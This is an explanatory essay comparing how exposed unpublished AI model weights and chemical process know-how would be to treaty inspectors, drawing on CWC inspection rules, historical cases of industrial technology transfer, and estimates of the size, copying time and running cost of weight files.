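# Why model weights are harder to protect from treaty inspectors than chemical process secrets

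## What would inspectors examine, and which secrets are at stake?

Model weights are the numbers that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does. The company that trains a model stores them in ordinary computer files, which most leading developers guard closely because anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Process know-how, a manufacturer's knowledge of how to make a chemical well, is also a commercially valuable secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), an arms control treaty in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, where they may learn more than the treaty requires. An international agreement on AI might one day expose companies that hold model weights to the same risk.

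### Training, weights and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long calculation. The program converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output.

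Training replaces the random values with useful ones. The program takes a passage of text, computes the probability p that the model gives to the word that really came next, and scores the error as L = −log p. The error is zero if the model gave the right word a probability of 1, and it grows as p shrinks. For each weight w the program then works out how a small change in w would change L, and shifts w a little in the direction that lowers the error:

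w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Developers repeat the step over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips. In later stages they have the model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the weights again, which is called reinforcement learning. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and the final checkpoint is the finished model.

Inference means running a trained model, whose weights no longer change. A server loads the weights into the memory of its chips and uses them to calculate an answer to a user's question. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so the worry about inspectors applies only to models whose weights are unpublished.

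An AI company's other secrets include algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models. These methods are often short enough to explain in conversation.

### Process know-how and trade secrets

The equation for a chemical reaction is often in a textbook or an old patent. Know-how covers what the equation leaves out, such as the temperature that gives the best yield, how fast to feed in an ingredient, how to prepare the catalyst, and which impurity in the raw material spoils a batch. A company writes some of this down in operating procedures and builds some of it into its equipment. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and do not fully write down. An experienced operator may notice that a batch is going wrong without being able to explain how.

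Unpublished model weights and the operating conditions of a chemical reactor can both qualify as trade secrets. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, protects information that people in the relevant field do not generally know and cannot easily get, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent holder, who can stop others from using a published invention, the holder of a trade secret cannot stop a rival who works it out independently, and so relies heavily on keeping outsiders away from it.

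### A routine inspection under the CWC

The CWC bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. The OPCW has 193 member states (Sofi, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, 2026). Its Technical Secretariat employs about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

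Inspectors visit ordinary factories because many chemicals with peaceful uses are also ingredients of weapons. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate trade there is in them. It also has a fourth group for plants whose equipment could make toxic chemicals. The UK government, in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists these limits for companies.

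| Group | What it covers | Amount that opens a site to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons and ingredients with little or no other use | Any declared production | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours |
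| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with a history as weapons and large commercial uses | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Plants that could switch to toxic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |

A British factory that uses a Schedule 2 chemical, for example, declares its quantities each year to the UK National Authority, the government office that handles the treaty. When the OPCW picks the site for inspection, it notifies the Authority, which telephones the company at once. Two to four inspectors then fly in, or up to six if they plan to take samples. The company has no say in who they are, but the British government must have accepted each of them. At the airport, British escorts read the mandate, which states the aims of the visit, and usually check the inspectors' equipment against an approved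 list.

At the factory, the company gives the inspectors a briefing of up to three hours. Until then they know little or nothing about the manufacturing process, because companies do not declare it. The inspectors set up in a room that they lock and seal whenever they leave it. After agreeing on a plan, they walk through the site, typically visiting the production plant, control room, laboratories, waste treatment works and warehouse. They question the staff and may watch them operate the equipment, but do not operate it themselves.

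The inspectors then use the site's records to draw up a mass balance, which checks whether the amount of the chemical the site made, bought or imported over the past three calendar years matches the amount it used, sold, exported, threw away or lost. A gap could mean that someone has diverted the chemical. They also look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and occasionally test samples, which the site's staff take while the inspectors watch. The UK government advises companies to have batch records, flow diagrams, piping and instrument diagrams and standard operating procedures ready, some of which contain the manufacturer's know-how.

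Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors draft a report of preliminary findings. The company can point out errors and sensitive material, and it agrees on the report's level of confidentiality. Before the inspectors leave, the escorts check that the inspectors' hard drives are blank and that no document leaves without the company's consent, but they cannot check what the inspectors remember. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

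A company can limit what inspectors see through managed access, which combines negotiated limits with a duty to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means. It cannot simply refuse. If the inspectors see too little to rule out Schedule 1 production, or cannot complete the mass balance, they may record an "uncertainty", which suggests to the other States Parties (countries bound by the treaty) that the host country is breaking its obligations. In Britain, the company may also face prosecution.

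British sites receive about ten inspections a year in total, and inspectors are likely to visit each Schedule 2 site every three or four years. The treaty also lets a State Party request a challenge inspection of another that it suspects of a violation. These inspections come with only 12 hours' notice and can cover undeclared sites, but according to the UK government no country has yet requested one.

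### What exists for AI

No known treaty sent inspectors into AI companies as of early December 2026. The OPCW has no authority over these companies and, as Sofi points out, cannot compel one to submit its test results for outside review. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that follow-up talks were still due on 17 November and that public statements did not say who would staff the channel. A French-led declaration the same month commits its signatories to share warnings of serious incidents, but Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, describes it as non-binding. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026),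 in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, still treat the checking of AI commitments between the two countries as needing more research and testing.

Any account of what AI inspectors would examine is partly guesswork. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 33 arms control treaties, propose a new body modelled on the OPCW. It would do most of its monitoring remotely, using data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others after an anomaly or at a state's request. Chemical inspectors can usually just check whether a substance is present. AI inspectors would have a harder task, according to the researchers, because they would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. To judge a capability, inspectors would probably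 have to run the model or study how the company trained it, and either would bring them close to the company's secrets.

Staffing adds to the problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer at a leading AI developer. An AI inspectorate would need people whom the inspected companies or their rivals would want to hire.

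Outsiders already work inside AI companies, mostly with the companies' consent. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator and a supervising committee of its board. The accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard explained in *US AI accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model, with independent experts if it wishes,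 and to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It may do so when a company's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a Union-wide risk.

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to resident inspectors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR staff have desks, company hardware and internal tools at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, but it can black out material in narrow categories fixed in advance. It generally does not show them the architecture of its models (the layout of the calculation), because evaluators may also work for other companies and the details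 could leak. A specialist could remember at least part of an architecture, so Anthropic is guarding against leaks from the evaluators' memories as well as their laptops.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its list of what they may see, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on the needs of each evaluation. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can query checkpoints from the middle of a training run without needing a copy of the file. OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of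 the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' scope is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. A company can set such limits because it negotiates the terms, whereas under a treaty like the CWC, governments would settle the inspectors' rights before the inspectors arrived.

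### Four properties for comparing the secrets

How much an inspector could take from either kind of site depends first on whether and how someone can get the secret out of the building: in memory, in a notebook, on a storage device or over a network. An inspector could easily memorise a reaction temperature or write it down. Model weights are far too numerous to memorise, so an inspector would need to copy them to a storage device or send them over a network.

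Secrets also differ in completeness. A secret is complete if someone who takes it can get the owner's result without the owner's staff, equipment or further instructions. A temperature is easy to remember, but it may be useless to a chemist who does not know how the company prepares its catalyst.

The difficulty of copying a secret is the money or time it takes to make a second working version once someone has access to the first. For a computer file, this is the price of storage and transmission, however much the original cost to produce, while for an operator's skill it is the time needed to teach another person.

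The last property is how soon a thief can use the secret. Running a stolen model requires chips, while using a stolen process requires a plant, which may take years to build if the thief has no existing plant to convert.

Model weights may be harder to protect from treaty inspectors than chemical process secrets, because a copy of the weights is complete and costs very little to make. The main reason to doubt this is that nobody can memorise weights and machines can check whether they are leaving a site, whereas a chemist can memorise a key process condition and walk out with it.

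## How much of a chemical process can an outsider take away?

A chemist who memorises a process condition leaves with one piece of a secret. Its value depends on how much of the rest the chemist's next employer already has. A rival with a similar plant may need only that figure, whereas a newcomer needs nearly everything.

### The parts of a process secret

Ammonia, the starting point for most nitrogen fertiliser, is a good example because the reaction itself is no secret. Nitrogen from the air combines with hydrogen under high pressure over a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction but is still there at the end:

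N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The German chemist Fritz Haber had continuous ammonia synthesis working in his laboratory by 1909. A team under Carl Bosch at the German company BASF began work on an industrial version in 1908 and opened the first plant in 1913, at Oppau near Ludwigshafen, according to BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant*. Bosch's team knew the reaction from the start but still spent five years working out the rest of the industrial process.

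A process secret has roughly six parts. The table lists what a visitor could learn about each by walking through a plant, talking to the staff and seeing some of the paperwork.

| Part | See it? | Record it? | Sample it? | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction route: what reacts with what, in which order | Partly, from tanks, pipes and labels | Yes, in a few words or a flow diagram | Yes, the ingredients and products | Everything that makes the route profitable |
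| Catalyst | Only when the vessel is open | Yes, if a document or an employee gives the recipe | Yes, and a laboratory can analyse a few grams | How to prepare it, how long it lasts and what ruins it |
| Operating conditions: temperature, pressure, flow rates | Yes, on gauges and screens | Yes, in a handful of numbers | No | The reasons for the values, and whether they suit other equipment |
| Equipment design | The outside and the layout | Roughly in a sketch, fully only from drawings | Rarely | Internal parts, alloys and exact dimensions |
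| Control settings: how valves and heaters respond when a reading drifts | Some of them, on control-room screens | Yes, from a file, but there may be hundreds | No | How to adjust them for another plant |
| Operator skill | Only its results | Hardly at all | No | Practice |

Any visitor to Oppau could have read the pressure, about 200 atmospheres, off a gauge and remembered it. To use that number, the visitor would have had to build a steel vessel that could safely hold hot hydrogen at that pressure. Bosch devoted his Nobel lecture to the apparatus, and said that hundreds of scientists had worked on the problems of high-pressure processes, for ammonia and other products (Bosch 1932).

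A design can also depend on one idea. *First Steps* (Travis, 2021) describes a converter, or reaction vessel, that the Italian chemist Luigi Casale had developed by 1920. It ran at up to 850 atmospheres but needed only ordinary steel, because the incoming gas flowed along the inside of the shell and cooled it. Casale also left some ammonia in the gas he recycled, which slowed the reaction and kept the catalyst from overheating. His process converted 15 to 18 per cent of the gas into ammonia, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for BASF's.

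Anyone could remember both of Casale's tricks after hearing them once. He had patented his inventions, so his licensees had the ideas in writing, but he also supplied them with converters and compressors made in Italy. Most licensees probably couldn't have built a converter from the ideas alone.

### Tacit knowledge

The historian Douglas O'Reagan studied how the Allies took technology from Germany after the Second World War. In *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (2014), he explains tacit knowledge with the example of a bicycle, whose price is easy to write down but which takes practice to ride. He draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins for the idea of tacit knowledge.

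Tacit knowledge can matter even when the work is all on paper. In a later summary of his research, O'Reagan cites Feynman diagrams, the line drawings that physicists use to organise calculations about particles. The historian David Kaiser found that physicists in the early Cold War could rarely learn the method from articles and instead picked it up from people who had learned it in person. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer similarly recommended in a 1948 interview that information be sent by "wrap[ping] it up in a person."

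Tacit knowledge can be written down, so the barrier it creates may not be permanent. Textbooks now teach Feynman diagrams, for example. A chemical company that writes down its operators' tricks, or programs them into a control system, also creates something a visitor could copy.

Nobody learns an operator's job during a CWC inspection that lasts a few days. But an inspector who had spent twenty years in the same branch of the industry would already have most of the skill, and might only need to see which of several familiar options the company had chosen.

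### Oppau after 1918

Allied chemists got into the Oppau works soon after the Armistice of November 1918. Britain badly wanted the ammonia process used there. During the war it had started its own research and planned a factory at Billingham in north-east England. A commission from the Ministry of Munitions visited Oppau and other German chemical works and gave the government a confidential report in February 1919. In April 1920 the government sold the unfinished Billingham site to the chemical company Brunner Mond and promised it access to the report. Article 172 of the Treaty of Versailles also required Germany to disclose how it made such chemicals.

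Five years later a minister told Parliament that the information from Oppau was "practically valueless" and that nobody in Britain was using it, according to Hansard (1925), the record of parliamentary debates. He had a reason to play it down, because an MP was asking what the government had handed to a private company and on what terms. In a longer written answer he was less dismissive, saying that the original plan for Billingham would have needed major changes because of what Britain had learned since the Armistice, particularly about chemical works in occupied Germany. The commission may therefore have helped Britain avoid building to a flawed plan, even if it could not teach anyone how to build an ammonia plant.

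Meinzer (1998), in *“Productive Collateral” or “Economic Sense?”*, attributes the British success to theft. French, British and American experts examined the Oppau plant, evidently with no tangible result. Britain, and later the United States, could use the technology only after two former BASF employees sold stolen blueprints to Brunner Mond. Meinzer is more cautious elsewhere in the study. He writes that one can only speculate about how well the espionage worked, though the factory inspections and BASF's impounded patent applications were at least no hindrance.

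Brunner Mond first made ammonia in a pilot plant in 1920, according to Grace's Guide's *ICI Billingham Division*. This was seven years after Oppau opened but only a year or so after the commission reported. The inspection was only part of the reason for this speed. The firm's new ammonia subsidiary employed the key scientists and engineers and sent them to see full-scale plants in Germany, the United States and France, according to Grace's Guide's *Synthetic Ammonia and Nitrates*. Wartime research, experienced staff, plant visits and stolen blueprints all contributed, and it is hard to say how much each one helped.

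The American attempt is a better test of what an outsider can gain from a visit and a sample. American officers visited Oppau in 1919, made useful observations and, Travis writes, probably took catalyst samples in secret. The samples went to the government's Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory in Washington, where Alfred Larson developed a catalyst similar to BASF's, no doubt with the help of the samples and German patents.

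The laboratory still took just over five years to solve most of the problems of the process, about as long as Bosch's team had needed to develop the original. It had fewer resources than BASF, so the samples may well have saved it some time, but the catalyst was only one of its problems. Its unit worked but made only three tons of ammonia a day, and the few American firms that copied it from 1924 onwards were too small to make fertiliser economically. DuPont, which became one of the two big American producers, instead acquired the rights to Casale's process in 1927.

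France had the best access, because its troops occupied the left bank of the Rhine, where BASF's works stood, until 1930. The French could send chemists into the plant whenever they liked, but they still thought BASF's cooperation was worth paying for. According to Meinzer, they reached an agreement, named after France's state nitrogen office, under which France would receive the technology in return for a share of the profits and arrangements about markets.

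### Germany after 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies had far more power over German companies than any treaty would give an inspector. American and British investigators could question managers and technicians, copy documents and mark machinery for removal as reparations. Germans who refused to cooperate could go to jail. According to O'Reagan, the American programme screened about 3 billion pages from factories and research institutes. An official British report at the end of 1946 counted 10,000 British investigators and about 600 American ones.

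Many of the British investigators came from private companies. The British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS), which ran the programme, put competitors on the same team so that each would stop the others from leaving the best material out of the report. But by October 1946 the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, had decided that the reports were "quite insufficient" for a new user, especially one with limited research facilities, to set up and operate a process.

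The chemical industry also considered first-hand visits important for learning a process. The textile and chemical company Courtaulds sent a team to a plant at Dormagen on the Rhine owned by I.G. Farben, the conglomerate that had absorbed BASF, then asked to go back because what it needed to build its own plant could "only be obtained from the Dormagen technicians." The Association of British Chemical Manufacturers argued that visits by individual firms would remove much of the trial and error in setting up a process, and that much of the know-how was "impossible to put into words."

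These firms had a motive to complain about the reports, because they wanted to go back without their competitors. But British officials reached a similar view for a different reason. At a meeting in July 1946 they agreed that the firms that sponsored investigators got almost all of the benefit. If they were right, investigators were taking home useful knowledge that never reached the reports. That counts against any claim that visitors pose little risk to a chemical plant's secrets, because these visitors were experts who went straight back to competing factories. A treaty inspector has much less time, and has no factory to go back to until leaving the inspectorate.

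Some of the disappointment arose because American investigators often found that they had little to learn from German industry, not because of tacit knowledge. For instance, O'Reagan found in the trade press of the time that the inspectors of the German synthetic rubber plants had concluded that American processes were better in many respects. German chemical companies did lead in several other technologies, and American chemical journals printed pages of detail about their processes.

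*Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, Cassidy's (2019) review of O'Reagan's book, credits the reparations programme with real gains for American chemical manufacturing, but overall the programme was only partly successful. Many microfilm reels went unread because they had no index. The Soviet Union took far more equipment than any treaty inspector could, shipping home whole buildings with their contents, but it never rebuilt many of them because it lacked the blueprints.

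The investigators seem to have rated drawings highly, though not as highly as a visit. In *Ammonia Synthesis*, part of a report on an outdated I.G. Farben plant, they advised anyone who wanted the company's latest ideas to visit its newer plant at Linz in Austria, or at least to study the designs and drawings, which came from Oppau.

How much time this saved is unclear. Companies reported their research savings in dollars, but O'Reagan notes that they generally did not explain how they calculated the figures.

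### DuPont's titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in products from paint to the filling of Oreo cookies. DuPont opened its first plant to make it by the chloride process in 1948. That process costs less and produces less waste than the older sulphate process, and DuPont's version can also use cheaper, lower-grade ore. *United States v. Liew* (Owens, 2017), an American appeals court opinion, describes how the process leaked without anyone breaking into a plant.

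In the early 1990s DuPont asked the Chinese government for $75 million to license the technology, and the government declined. Walter Liew, an electrical engineer and businessman in California, tried to supply it instead. In 1997 he met Robert Maegerle and Tim Spitler, two engineers who had worked at DuPont's titanium dioxide plants, and hired both as consultants. Each had certified on retiring that he had returned all confidential material, but Spitler still had boxes of documents, which he later sold to Liew. Spitler's lawyer claimed that DuPont had sent Spitler the boxes when he retired, and that he therefore thought they were worthless.

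Prosecutors listed five trade secrets. One was the process as a whole, and the other four were documents:

- a drawing of the oxidation section of DuPont's plant at Edge Moor, Delaware
- a flow sheet of the same plant's reaction area
- a report on how to model the mixing of the gases by computer
- the basic data for a plant making 60,000 tons a year

Many individual facts in these papers were public. The trial judge told the jury that a novel combination of public facts can still be a trade secret, and prosecutors argued that patents and textbooks would not help anyone design a plant. On that view, DuPont's secret was a large set of choices that worked together, which an inspector could not take away as a single number.

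Liew made substantial progress with the papers and the two engineers, even though neither his firm nor the seven to ten employees he hired for the work had a background in titanium dioxide. In 2005 the firm won a $6.18 million contract from Pangang Group, a Chinese company, to convert an existing plant to the chloride process, and in 2009 it won a $17.8 million contract for a new plant. Two consulting firms that Pangang hired to review the new project concluded that the technology came from DuPont's Edge Moor plant.

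It is unclear whether the copied plant would have worked. DuPont sued in 2011, some 14 years after Liew met the engineers, and at Liew's sentencing DuPont told the court that nobody had yet used the stolen technology. Liew's notes of his talks with Spitler record that a plant would fail without experienced start-up and maintenance staff, "[e]ven with the best technology with stolen prints." Spitler was selling that kind of experience, so he had a motive to stress it. Maegerle called himself "an oxidizer man, not a chlorinator man," so even an experienced engineer knew only part of the process. The lawsuit and an FBI investigation interrupted the project, so the lack of a working plant does not prove that the information was inadequate. The appeals court rejected Liew's challenges to his trade-secret convictions, but it reversed two other convictions and sent the case back for a review of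 interview notes that the prosecution had not disclosed.

In 1967 DuPont had also agreed to build an entire plant at Ashtabula, Ohio, for a competitor, the paint maker Sherwin-Williams, which promised to keep the technology confidential for 15 years. Sherwin-Williams sold the plant in the 1970s, and DuPont was still the world's largest producer four decades later. However, the plant could use only high-grade ore, so its owners never had the technology for low-grade ore that was at the centre of the criminal case.

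Liew's project took years of paid help from insiders, and the documents came from a former employee's boxes. An inspector visiting for a few days would see less. But the case suggests that know-how doesn't always stay with the plant and its staff, because companies write much of it down and retiring employees can take documents with them. An inspector who could photograph a flow sheet and a basic data document would have two of the four papers on the prosecutors' list.

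### When one fact is enough

In some processes, a company's whole advantage may be a single fact. Suppose two companies make the same chemical in similar reactors, and one has discovered an additive that doubles the life of its catalyst. The other already has the plant, the operators and a catalyst supplier, so it needs only the name of the additive and a rough amount, which an inspector could remember without writing anything down. It would still have to test how to prepare the new catalyst, but it could skip the search through hundreds of alternatives.

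Such a fact is sometimes worth little. Soon after the CWC came into force, Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, wrote in *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Ban* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) that an inspection might reveal a process that gives a company a small but significant edge, such as a saving of a few cents per ton on a bulk chemical. At five cents a ton, a plant that makes 500,000 tons a year would save $25,000 a year. Tucker gave no calculation and was probably illustrating how thin the margins on bulk chemicals are, so his figure can't be applied to every chemical secret. DuPont's asking price for a licence, for example, was 3,000 times that annual saving.

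Tucker saw higher stakes in biotechnology, where companies feared that an inspector would secretly take a sample of a genetically engineered microbe and have a laboratory read its DNA. The thief would still have to learn how to grow the microbe in large tanks and purify the product. But the microbe would copy itself, whereas Larson had to work out how to make more of the catalyst that American officers probably took from Oppau.

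## What does a copy of the weights give its holder?

Someone with a copy of the weights can use them as soon as the file is on a suitable computer, whereas a thief who steals an engineered microbe still has to grow it. Each further copy of the weights does the same calculation as the first.

Mistral Large 4, a large language model from the French company Mistral AI, is a good example because anyone can examine its weights. Mistral offered a preview on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Outsiders have since shown what they can do with them, which gives some idea of what a thief could do with similar weights that a company keeps secret.

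### File size and copying time

The size of the file is the number of weights, which developers usually call parameters, multiplied by the storage that each one takes up. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Its main version stores each of them in one byte, or eight bits:

1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes (TB)

This agrees with the published size of just over 1 TB in Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). A portable drive that fits in a pocket can hold that much. A network connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would copy the file in

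(1.05 × 10¹² × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 840 seconds

or 14 minutes. An ordinary 100-megabit office line would need about 23 hours, and so would a fast line with an egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time) set at the same rate.

Storing each weight less precisely makes the file smaller. Eight bits can represent 256 values, and four bits only 16. In a simple version of the method, a program takes a small block of weights, such as 0.70, −0.31 and 0.12, and chooses a scale for the block, here 0.1. It divides each weight by the scale and rounds to a whole number, which gives 7, −3 and 1. When the model runs, the server multiplies these numbers by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30 and 0.10. The small errors usually do little harm because each answer depends on billions of weights.

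Mistral's 1.05 trillion weights would fill about 525 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte each, but the four-bit version takes up about 610 GB. One reason is that the format also stores scaling factors, which NVIDIA, the chip company that designed it, says have a higher precision than the weights. An eight-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the file size to about 590 GB. The remaining 20 GB or so probably comes from parts of the model that Mistral left at higher precision.

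Outsiders have compressed the model further. Spider's Web lists a two-bit version of 298 GB, and Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, mentions a one-bit version of 233 GB, though he adds that there is no public measure of how much this reduces quality.

| Version of Mistral Large 4 | File size | Average bits per parameter | Copying time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit | 1.05 TB | 8 | 14 minutes |
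| Four-bit | 610 GB | 4.6 | 8 minutes |
| Smallest two-bit | 298 GB | 2.3 | 4 minutes |
| One-bit | 233 GB | 1.8 | 3 minutes |

Four bits per weight seem to be enough for most purposes. *Mistral Large 3*, from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends the four-bit version of Mistral's previous large model because it performs much like the eight-bit one and needs less memory. The developers saw worse results on inputs of more than about 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and slightly worse results on images. A thief in a hurry might accept that, but if the company had no four-bit version, the thief would first have to make one on the company's computers.

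Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, generally don't disclose the size of their current ones, so open models have to serve as a guide. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares seven open models, from GLM-5.3-Flash with 320 billion parameters to Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the same 10-gigabit connection would copy the smallest in about 4 minutes and the largest in about 37. Even a closed model ten times the size of Mistral Large 4 would take less than two and a half hours to copy.

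### Why a copy works like the original

Besides the weights, a working model needs a description of its architecture, a tokenizer and serving software, all much smaller than the weights. The description gives the number of layers and how they connect. The tokenizer is a table for turning text into numbered tokens and back. The serving software loads the weights onto the chips and handles users' requests. With these, a copy produces the same probabilities for the next word as the original, apart from tiny rounding differences between types of chip.

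Running an open model takes very little skill. The vLLM guide gives a single command that starts Mistral Large 3. Sample code in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* then sends questions to a server on the user's own machine. The code also downloads the model's standing instructions and sets how random its word choices can be. An engineer can follow these steps without contacting Mistral.

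Spider's Web reported that within weeks of the release of Mistral Large 4, outsiders had it running on an Apple desktop computer and on workstations with several professional graphics cards. Walter Liew, by contrast, had DuPont's drawings and two of its former engineers, but 14 years after he met the engineers, nobody had used the stolen technology. The comparison overstates how easily a thief could run a closed model, because Mistral wanted people to run its model and helped them do so.

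Someone who took only the weights of a closed model would get no instructions for using them, but could infer much of the architecture, because weight files normally list the name and dimensions of each table of numbers. An engineer could guess the missing details and test each guess by running the model, since a wrong guess would usually produce gibberish or noticeably worse answers. It would be simpler to also take the architecture description and the tokenizer, which together are usually only a few megabytes. Knowing the architecture therefore makes stolen weights easier to use, which gives Anthropic another reason to keep those details from the METR evaluators in its offices.

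A thief needs the whole file, or very nearly. Much of Mistral Large 4, a "mixture of experts" model, consists of 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts. Each step of the calculation uses only four of them and one that is always active, according to news.at. That amounts to about 52 billion parameters, or 5 per cent of the total. But different tokens go to different experts, so the server has to keep all of them in memory, and a twentieth of the file would not be a small working model.

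### What the holder needs to run it

The main requirement is memory. According to Lautier, Mistral asks for four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 data-centre chips to run the four-bit version. news.at found that every example in Mistral's technical description of the model uses eight chips. Older hardware can also work. LeMagIT's *Mistral 3* reports that the four-bit version of the previous model runs on a server with eight A100s, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2020.

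The Apple computer that ran Mistral Large 4 had 512 GB of memory, which is too little for the 610 GB version, so it must have used a more compressed one. It produced about 15 tokens a second, which is enough for one patient user but too slow for a business with customers. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists a price of $2.10 per million output tokens. At that price, a full day of the computer's output would be worth $2.72.

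Without enough memory, the model runs so slowly that it is almost useless. Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF* describes a laptop-class Apple machine with 64 GB of memory that ran Kimi K3 by reading the weights from a drive as needed. It took about 16 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take more than two hours. Unsloth, a company that compresses models for others to run, reports that a one-bit version produced 36 tokens a second on four B200 GPUs.

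A company or government could easily afford a suitable server, though it would be expensive for a person. Suppose, for illustration, that a B200 rents for $5 an hour. Eight would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. Electricity would be a minor expense for a holder who owned the chips. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral's training cluster draws about 10 megawatts for 4,000 chips. At that rate of 2.5 kilowatts per chip, eight chips would use about $26,000 of electricity a year at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

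The holder also needs engineers. A senior engineer at a leading AI developer can cost more than the server, going by the salaries that Andersson Sundén and colleagues quote. But running one server with free software is much easier than developing a model, and many people outside the leading AI developers can do it.

### Running cost compared with development cost

Someone with a copy of the weights can run Mistral's model on four to eight chips. Mistral needed about 4,000 chips to train it, 500 to 1,000 times as many, and needed them for a long time.

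Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between the preview and the release of the weights. If it used all 4,000 chips, this took about 2 million chip-hours, which an eight-chip server would need nearly 29 years to supply. At the same assumed $5 per chip-hour, those three weeks cost about $10 million. These figures exclude the earlier, longer part of the training.

Besides training, a developer pays for researchers, data, failed experiments and the buildings that house the chips. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, and Journal du Net reports that a large part of it will go on research and computing power. heise online's *Mistral AI* also reports an $830 million loan for a data centre near Paris. These sums will also pay for later models and for serving customers, so they don't measure what Mistral Large 4 cost. But a thief who copied the weights would have such a model without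 raising money on something like this scale, as a company developing its own would have to.

The gap is probably wider for the leading closed models. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, told Journal du Net that the biggest competitors use between several hundred thousand and a million chips. He has an interest in making Mistral look efficient, and the figure may include chips that serve customers. Still, a competitor that trained a model on 300,000 chips would have used 3,750 times as many as a thief who needed 80 to run it.

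Someone who steals a chemical process still has to pay for most of what the owner paid for. Pangang Group, Liew's Chinese customer, would have had to build and staff its new plant before it could sell any pigment from it. Most of the expense of an AI model goes into producing the weights, so a thief who wants the model for its own use avoids most of what the developer spent. A company that wanted to take the developer's customers would still need thousands of chips to serve them and some way to explain where its model came from.

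### What a copy offers that a subscription does not

A copy of the weights is valuable mainly because the developer no longer controls how the holder uses the model. Saving on fees would hardly justify the trouble of stealing it, since anyone can pay Mistral for answers at a few dollars per million tokens, and OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to their models.

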